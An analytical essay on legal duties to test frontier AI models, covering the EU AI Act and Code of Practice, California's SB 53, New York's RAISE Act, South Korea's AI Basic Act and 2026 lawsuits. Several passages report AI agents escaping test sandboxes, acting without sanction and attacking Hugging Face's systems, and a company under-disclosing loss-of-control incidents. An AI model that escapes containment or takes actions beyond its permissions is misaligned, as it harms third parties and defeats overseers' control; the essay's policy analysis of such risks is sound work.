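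The final Code kept that default but narrowed it. *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, describes "significant streamlining" of the Safety and Security chapter, which went from 16 commitments to 10. The drafters removed the separate commitment on outsiders and put the requirement in an appendix on model evaluations. This did little harm, because signatories have to follow the appendix when they evaluate a model. The narrower scope matters more, because outsiders would have assessed the risk as a whole under the third draft but only have to evaluate the model under the final text. They could therefore find that a model helps novices make a pathogen without giving any view on whether the company should release it.

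A signatory can skip external evaluation if its model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and still couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company might also fail to find one because it offered poor terms.

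The rules on outside access after a model's release are far more detailed than anything in the summit texts. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced model versions, including ones with minimal safeguards, unless an equally safe model is available. They must publish how they choose these evaluators, and they may not retaliate against good-faith testers who follow the disclosure rules. Signatories can normally delay publication of the testers' findings for no more than 30 business days.

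It's harder to establish who asked for the changes. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, complained that the external risk assessments in the third draft were burdensome. Safety researchers and campaigners wanted compulsory outside testing. The final text gave each side something, as a compromise would, but the drafters also had their own reasons to shorten the chapter. According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), working-group members commented through a survey that closed on 30 March 2025. Those responses would be better evidence than the drafts, especially if one proposed replacing "assessments" with "evaluations".

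The Paris Declaration of November 2026 asked less of seven companies than they had already agreed to under the Code. Of the nine companies on the Dutch copy of the declaration, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had already signed the Code. They had therefore accepted outside evaluation, with two listed exceptions, for any systemic-risk model they sold in Europe. In Paris they promised only to support outside evaluation as far as was "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". For these companies, that phrase may weaken the promise less than it seems to, since the Code is one of their existing arrangements.

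### What the drafters took from companies and from Seoul

A 2025 study published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, compared the third draft of the code with what companies had already written about themselves. Stelling, who later scored company frameworks for SaferAI, and other researchers searched the frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure. For most measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

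So the drafters mostly asked for things that several companies had already described doing or planning. The companies did not necessarily comply already, because a passage can be relevant to a measure but commit the company to much less, and the researchers declined to treat their matches as evidence of legal compliance. The study also compares only documents, so it doesn't show how many of the described tests anyone ran.

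The Seoul summit probably helped indirectly. Companies had rushed to publish frameworks before the Paris summit, a month before the third draft, so the drafters had more examples than they would have had a year earlier.

There is less direct evidence. The Overview doesn't name the Seoul commitments when it describes how signatories write frameworks and identify, analyse and accept risks. It does name the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose officially endorsed guidance signatories use to identify risks. That network began as a "shared ambition" in the Seoul Statement of Intent, so one of the vaguest promises made in Seoul has had a documented effect on the Code.

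The evidence that the companies' own Seoul pledges shaped the Code is mostly the resemblance between the two texts. Both include frameworks, risk thresholds and a promise not to go ahead if the risk is too high. The most telling overlap is a smaller one about outside input. The Code requires a framework to describe how such input, including from governments, influences decisions on development and deployment, while the Seoul pledges include a promise to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". The drafters may have drawn on the Seoul text itself or on the frameworks that companies wrote to satisfy it. The idea of thresholds could also have come from company frameworks that predate Seoul.

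### Did the industry write its own duties?

Critics object that legislators passed a short testing clause and left the difficult details to a voluntary document, which the regulated companies helped to shape. In their view, the companies then decide the most important details themselves. In November 2026, several groups including The Future Society and CeSIA made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders. They said that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, for example about computing power and test results.

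The criticism is only partly right about the Code. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission could have rejected it and imposed its own rules. If the Code had only repeated what companies wanted, Meta would have had little reason to refuse to sign. The criticism is much stronger for the frameworks, where a company writes the threshold it will later have to meet.

The usual defence of leaving specific tests out of the statute is that they would soon be obsolete. If Parliament had listed the best biology tests of March 2024 in Article 55, companies would now have to run tests that their models pass easily and that reveal very little, and they could present the results as proof of compliance. Changing the list would mean amending the Act, which took about three years to pass, while the Code went from first draft to final version in eight months.

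As with the declarations, this justifies leaving the test methods open, but it does not justify letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable or omitting outside evaluators from the article. The Code sets deadlines and makes external evaluation the default, which shows that drafters can settle such matters without naming benchmarks.

### What signing changes

A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by Article 55. Signing only affects how it shows compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, which covers documentation and copyright, providers "may rely on codes of practice" until a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard) is published. Companies that follow neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". Article 55 has the same arrangement for systemic risk.

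The AI Act reserves the "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards, so the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* goes too far in saying that regulators will assume a company following the Code meets the law. Signing the Code gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies and, according to the Commission, less paperwork and more legal certainty. It wouldn't protect a company whose own reports revealed that it had skipped the tests.

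By August 2026, the Commission's list looked like this:

| What they signed | Companies that also signed in Seoul | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| All three chapters (21) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Safety and Security only (1) | xAI | None |

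xAI has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta is missing altogether, and so are DeepSeek, Alibaba and every other major Chinese developer. Nine of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments are on the list. The total of 22 makes the safety chapter look more widely adopted than it is, because many of these companies have no model with systemic risk and so nothing to do under it.

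### The powers that began in August 2026

In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 but did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now use four powers over newer models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets them out article by article. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* and Blue Note Logic's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* reproduce the conditions for testing a model.

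| Article | What the Commission can do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through an API (a software connection) or to source code | Only if the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level; the AI Office consults the AI Board first |
| 93 | Order a company to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Usually after a structured dialogue with the company |
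| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Covers refusal to give access to a model as well as breaches of the main duties |

Article 92 lets the AI Office test models that companies haven't chosen to show it, which the British and American institutes could not do in 2024. The Office needs one of the listed grounds to do so, so it has no right to test every model before release. Its request for access must also state its reasons and a deadline.

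The Article 93 dialogue also provides a little-noticed route from soft law to hard law. A company can offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can then make them binding. For example, a promise to let outside evaluators test each new model for a month could become an enforceable duty for that company alone, with no change to the Act or the Code.

The Commission has few people to do all this. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. They can read frameworks and spot contradictions, but they could hardly repeat the full testing programmes of several leading developers. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run evaluations on its behalf, which helps if it can find experts who aren't already working for the companies. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI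 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser. The channels may matter more than extra testers, since an employee can reveal a test that the company never mentioned.

### What the Commission has done with them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed the requests two days later in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She didn't name the recipients, but they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they protect models from theft, how they monitor use after release, and how much access they give external evaluators. It sent separate questions about copyright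 to more than 30 companies.

These first requests were mild. Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that ignores one can expect a further request before it risks a fine for failing to respond. Still, the AI Office was now officially inquiring about external evaluators, a subject the Act addresses only in a recital.

By then, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Brando Benifei, one of the members of Parliament who had steered the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced"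 and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen also reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The testing is useful, but Article 92 gives its powers to the Commission and its AI Office, not to ENISA.

In October, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. It had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November, the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices.

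On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Article 55 had therefore reached the fourth stage of the five-stage scale but not yet the fifth. It was not fully enforced, because the Commission had not found anyone in breach, ordered any changes or imposed a fine.

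The Act may not apply to these incidents at all, a doubt that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised early on. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. But Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that come from a model's development, and Bloomberg's sources thought the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment. The answer may differ from model to model. Stan identified one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship, and if Sol was already on sale in Europe, the exclusion fits it much less well than it fits an unreleased model. If the exclusion covers all the models, one could attack other companies during its own safety tests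 without its developer having breached the duty to test.

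## What do laws and proposals outside the EU require on testing?

The doubt over whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing is a doubt about timing. Timing is one of seven questions that a binding duty to test has to answer:

1. Which models does the duty cover?
2. At what moment must the testing happen: during training, before the developer's own staff rely on the model, or before public release?
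3. Who does the testing, the developer or somebody independent of it?
4. What access do the testers get, for instance to a version with its safeguards switched off?
5. Which risks must they test for?
6. What result counts as a pass?
7. What happens to a developer that skips the tests, or whose model fails them?

A law can leave some of these open and still be binding. Norvia's law had no pass mark, so a company could submit a form showing very poor results and release the model a month later. The American state laws leave even more open.

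### The testing bill that California's governor vetoed

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to test AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill, describes SB 1047's requirements. Before release, developers would have had to assess whether a model could cause or enable critical harm, and keep the results. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor to check their compliance. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and a developer whose model caused harm could have had to pay up to 10% of the computing cost of training it.

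That covers most of the seven questions, though "unreasonable" is a vague standard. A new state board would have issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The OECD's 2019 principles used the same word, but American lawyers have long used it in negligence and product-safety cases, so the shared wording isn't evidence of OECD influence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also wrote, "Safety protocols must be adopted", and asked a group of experts to advise on what should come next.

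### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed the replacement, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

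Business groups objected to the revenue test because a small company can build a dangerous model, and they cited DeepSeek as an example. Newsom's experts had made the same point. From January 2027, California's technology department must advise the legislature each year on whether to change these thresholds.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, assessment by third parties and the risks of using its own models internally. The law defines the relevant risks fairly precisely. A catastrophic risk is one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

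- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. This sets the deadline that the Seoul pledge lacked in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the developer may publish the report on the same day it releases the model, so nobody is guaranteed time to read it first.

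The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The EU could fine the same company €15 million.

### How following a framework differs from testing

SB 53 does not require developers to run any particular test. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

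Suppose one developer's framework promises four weeks of biological-weapons tests by an outside laboratory before each release, while a competitor's promises whatever assessment its staff consider suitable. If both companies release a model after one afternoon of in-house tests, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Because the frameworks are published, customers and journalists can compare them, which encourages companies to promise more, but it's hard to know which incentive is stronger.

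The first developer can also rewrite its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, this rule would let it drop the outside laboratory, release the model the next day and publish the new framework and justification three weeks later. Its release report would still have to disclose, at the time of release, how far outsiders had been involved.

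SB 53 also limits the second developer. It defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document without an assessment arguably isn't a framework. But the assessment doesn't have to involve testing. A few experts could reason on paper that a model is too weak to help with a weapon, and the developer could report their conclusion. The law also prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about the risks or its own compliance, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

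California also left out the strongest Seoul promise, which was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's threshold. Developers must describe how they review their safeguards when deciding on a release, but the law doesn't forbid them to release a model that exceeds the threshold. The promise becomes a legal duty only if a company includes it in its SB 53 framework, which the law requires the company to comply with, and the duty lasts at least until the framework is next revised.

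Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* found that much of the law, SB 53, codifies what major companies already claimed to do. Adam Billen, who spoke for the bill at a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, said it would be the first to "actually hold them accountable to those promises". But according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so the attorney general has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion to detect violations.

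An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030 and set a maximum penalty of $10 million. Legislators removed the audits and cut the penalty to answer opponents' concerns. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and the committee noted that outside red-teamers and auditors would lose protection. That is an odd choice for a law that relies on tip-offs, because companies hire red-teamers and auditors to find problems.

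The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. A Californian developer that saw the same behaviour in its own tests might not have had to report any of it.

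### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter but ended up close to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers have no duties under it yet.

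MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the amendment replaced much of the bill's text with language from California's law. The first version of the bill required third-party auditors, but lawmakers dropped that requirement, as in California. The maximum penalties fell to a tenth of what the legislature had passed in June 2025, and are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

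The amended text, New York State Senate bill S. 8828, still differs from SB 53 in a few ways. Developers must describe "in detail" in their frameworks how they handle the same ten subjects. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and charge large developers for its running costs.

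New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, much like a licence requirement. The contents listed in the act are the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, so a developer could file a complete statement for an untested model. The office decides the statement's form and what information it requires. It might later try to ask about testing, but a developer might well argue that the act doesn't allow that.

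The federal government may displace both laws. A week before Hochul signed, President Trump issued an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An executive order can't override a state statute without an act of Congress, a court ruling or a federal rule authorized by Congress. New York still completed its amendment three months later. California's legislators had planned for federal preemption, since SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". Both states can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of their own.

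### Where Seoul and the G7 appear in the record

SB 53 doesn't mention the Seoul commitments or the G7's Hiroshima code, and neither do the duties and definitions in New York's amended act. Both laws require developers to explain how they incorporate "international standards", which most naturally means technical standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. A developer could cite the Hiroshima code as an international standard, or it could explain that it incorporates very little from such standards.

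SB 53's findings cite a report by experts Newsom appointed, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report names both the Seoul commitments and the G7 code as existing policies on transparency, and recommends harmonising new rules with existing ones where appropriate. The Seoul commitments therefore reached the second of the five stages, citation, in a document that the legislature then relied on.

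The strongest textual evidence that international declarations influenced these laws concerns security. Bommasani and colleagues describe protecting "unreleased model weights" from insiders and outsiders as a priority, and cite the G7 code and the Seoul commitments as evidence that this priority is global. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover the security of "unreleased model weights" against "internal or external parties". The phrase had already appeared in the companies' 2023 White House commitments and in the Seoul text. It could plausibly have passed from these texts into SB 53, though a legislative adviser who had read a few company policies could have arrived at the same wording.

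The evidence that international declarations influenced testing laws comes mostly from lawmakers' statements. In a press release entitled *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Senator Scott Wiener's office said that companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments on safety testing and safety protocols, and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". All four had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, and the office didn't specify which it meant. The statute's findings describe publishing a framework as "an industry best practice" that not all developers follow consistently, and New York's findings use nearly the same words. The Seoul deadline had helped to make that practice common, so the summit probably made a law requiring it easier to pass.

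Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, so the idea of a Californian testing law can't have come from Seoul. SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the experts' report inspired SB 53, according to the committee's analysis.

The statutes show clearer traces of two other international texts. Both states' definitions of an AI model are very close to the OECD's 2023 wording, including the phrases "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". But neither statute credits the OECD, and the wording may have reached them through other legislation.

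The other text is the International AI Safety Report, which the Californian committee relied on for its account of the risks. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* quotes the report's warnings about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It also quotes a sentence from the Californian experts' report saying that the chance to set up AI governance will not last forever. Legislators in both states used the summits' scientific report to justify legislating, but neither state's law mentions the summits' pledges on testing.

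### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea hosted the summit where companies made the framework pledge, and its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems trained with computation above a threshold set by government decree, currently 10²⁶ operations. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

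This is closer to a direct duty than SB 53 is, because a company has to assess risks whether or not it has promised to. But the article doesn't require a test before release or an outside evaluator, and it doesn't set a pass mark. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation and fine it up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, if it ignores the order. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. For a company that can afford to train such a system, the order and the publicity would matter far more than the fine.

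### Voluntary tests in Washington and proposals for compulsory ones

The US government still depends on each company's consent to test its frontier models. An executive order in June 2026 sought voluntary access to these models, and the accord that companies signed at the White House that September was also voluntary.

The June export-control order against Fable 5 was compulsory, but it rested on a power to stop a model, not on a general right to test one first. This is arguably worse for developers than a testing requirement, because they can lose a product without knowing in advance which test it had to pass.

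Also in June, Anthropic proposed mandatory tests backed by a power to block a model's release. This was a considerable change from 2025, when it endorsed SB 53 and praised the bill for relying on disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It had also warned that without a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. Mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic's competitors too, which would remove one of the company's reasons for dropping its pause pledge in February 2026. The tests might also favour large companies that already have testing departments over smaller ones.

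In July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed that review should begin as voluntary and later become compulsory. This would give evaluators time to develop reliable methods before any release depended on them, and the ambiguous biology results that Anthropic reported suggest they need that time. The risk is that review never becomes compulsory, because companies that dislike their results would have a reason to argue that the methods aren't ready. Setting a fixed date for the change would make it harder to delay, as the Seoul deadline did for frameworks.

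The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, addressed the seventh question when it criticised a draft framework whose evaluator could not block a release. An evaluator without that power can still be useful if it publishes its findings or if another authority can act on them. Otherwise, a developer can take the test, disagree with the result and release the model anyway. Giving the evaluator a veto also carries a risk, because a badly designed test could keep a harmless model off the market. That risk is a reason to allow appeals, but only a weak reason to deny the evaluator a veto.

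### How few of the middle powers' rules are binding

Most countries have no domestic frontier developer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues call such jurisdictions middle powers if they still have influence as markets or rule-makers, and they count the EU as one. France and Canada qualify because, by outside estimates, neither Mistral nor Cohere has trained a model above California's threshold.

The researchers reviewed the laws, guidance, strategies and proposals of twenty jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026 and sorted individual provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluation and verification, prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

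The 22% figure is a rough measure because it weights every provision equally. One enforceable duty in a large market could matter more than a dozen paragraphs of guidance. The finding on evaluation is more telling because it doesn't depend on the counting method. These governments have evaluation bodies, but almost none of those bodies have the power to act on their findings. The governments' prohibitions also mostly concern how people use an AI system, and only about one in five concerns what the system can do. A regulator enforcing a prohibition on use usually has to wait until someone misuses the model.

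Schwab and colleagues found that definitions of general-purpose AI are concentrated in guidance and strategy documents, and that three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define it. This qualifies the pattern of definitions passing easily from declarations into law, because a definition in a strategy document isn't legally binding.

Anton Leicht, whose argument the study examines, thinks middle powers have little leverage over AI companies based elsewhere and should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders rather than try to bind developers. The study responds that governments could close several gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement. Kenya and Nigeria are already drafting duties for AI providers that are among the most demanding in the sample.

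Much depends on whether a test required in one country protects people in another. One view in the literature is that a company can give its European customers full safety documents and everyone else the minimum, since keeping two sets of paperwork costs little. Another is that a company that signs the EU's Code of Practice will probably apply its safety measures everywhere, because they apply to the model itself. The second view seems stronger for testing, because a developer that has tested a model for the EU has tested the same model it sells in Kenya. But Kenya's government may never see the results, and it would have no say in what happens if they are bad.

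### The seven questions, answered

The table compares the three laws with the EU's rules, including the parts that apply only to companies that have signed the Code of Practice.

| Question | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | South Korea, AI Basic Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Over 10²⁶ training operations; main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Systems above 10²⁶ training operations | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
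| At what moment? | Summary of assessments due at or before release | Same as California | Throughout the system's life; no fixed point before release | Under the Code, during development and before release |
| Tested by whom? | Developer decides, and must disclose outsiders' involvement | Same as California | No outside evaluator required | Developer; the Code also requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
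| With what access? | No rule | No rule | No rule for testers | Under the Code, access for outside evaluators; the Commission can demand access in listed circumstances |
| For which risks? | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or crimes, and loss of control, above a set scale of harm | Same as California | Risks in general | Systemic risks, including a list in the Code |
| Against what pass mark? | Developer's own thresholds | Developer's own thresholds | None | Under the Code, developer's own definition of acceptable risk, which the AI Office can challenge |
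| With what consequence? | Up to $1 million per violation; no power to block release | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; no power to block release over test results | Corrective order; fine of up to 30 million won for ignoring it | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |

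## Can a voluntary pledge bind a company when no statute repeats it?

California, New York and South Korea all let developers decide whether outsiders check their models. But in September 2026, six companies promised the White House that outsiders would check their safety controls. No statute in those places repeats the promise. A company that broke it could still lose in court, because general law on deception, negligence and contracts also applies to AI companies.

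Suppose a developer pledges at a summit to have outside experts test each of its models before release, then releases one without outside testing. Critics could try to hold the developer to its pledge through consumer-protection law, negligence, a contract, or a deadline with an outside audit.

### Consumer-protection law

Consumer-protection law is the most promising route in the United States, because a government can sue under it without having a contract or showing that anyone was injured. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, calls a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits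 unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under that law, a practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whether or not the company meant to.

This test is hard to apply to a pledge because a pledge concerns the future. If the developer sincerely planned to use outside testers but later ran out of time, its pledge wasn't false when made. The case against the developer is much easier to make if it never meant to keep the pledge, or if it still claims on its website after the release that outsiders test every model. Vague wording protects the developer, since a promise to support testing "as appropriate" can hardly be false.

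A company's statement doesn't have to appear in an advertisement. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's supreme court allowed a suit over what Nike had told the public about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, partly in press releases and letters. The parties settled in 2003, so no court decided whether the statements were false. An AI company could argue that its case differs because a summit pledge is a policy statement addressed to governments, and the US constitution protects policy statements more strongly than sales talk.

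### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face that July. The state alleges that about 700 of the company's AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes a public nuisance as interference with rights that a community or a substantial number of people share.

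For the deception claim, the state relies on OpenAI's own assurances. It alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) secure enough to contain them, that these statements were misleading, and that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint's introduction, which sets out the state's main argument, names neither the Seoul commitments nor any other pledge to a government. That is probably sensible, because most pledges are too vague to disprove, whereas server logs can disprove a claim that a test environment is secure.

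According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If so, OpenAI may have misled people by omission even if everything it published was accurate.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also pointed to OpenAI's actions since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. These actions are a better defense against the charge of carelessness than against the charge of deception, because a company can work hard on a problem after an accident and still have misdescribed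 it beforehand.

The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. Such an order would bind only OpenAI, but it could specify how the company must contain its models during tests, which no summit text does. If a judge accepts the claim, a developer that had made no safety promises could face the same kind of order.

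The state is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, they would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted every user who saw a misleading statement, the total could reach billions. California judges have a lot of discretion over how to count violations. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic-mesh implants, after the trial judge counted misleading communications individually.

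### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). They also invoke the Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

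The nonprofits rely mainly on the companies' warnings rather than their promises. They cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' acknowledgements that the technology could someday destroy humanity (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Such warnings help prove that the companies knew about the danger, but they are a poor basis for a deception claim because it is hard to argue that a company hid a risk its executives warned the public about.

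That leaves the other two branches of the law. Under the "unlawful" branch, the nonprofits must identify another law that each practice breaks, and no California statute forbids companies from building superintelligence. Under the "unfair" branch, they would have to persuade a judge to weigh a whole industry's harms against its benefits. Private plaintiffs, unlike an attorney general, must also show that they lost money or property. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that an advocacy group can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a harmful practice, so the nonprofits may be able to meet it. Still, they are asking for a far more drastic order than California is, and they have a weaker legal basis for it.

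By 13 November, none of the defendants had filed a response, and no court had ruled on the allegations, Bot Mutiny reported.

### Negligence

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and thereby caused harm. A pledge mostly helps to prove the second point. When many developers have promised to assess their models before release, a court can treat those promises as evidence that such assessments are reasonable and feasible.

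An industry pledge is only evidence of what counts as reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent even if it kept a weak industry pledge, and might not be negligent for breaking a very demanding one if it had taken other reasonable precautions.

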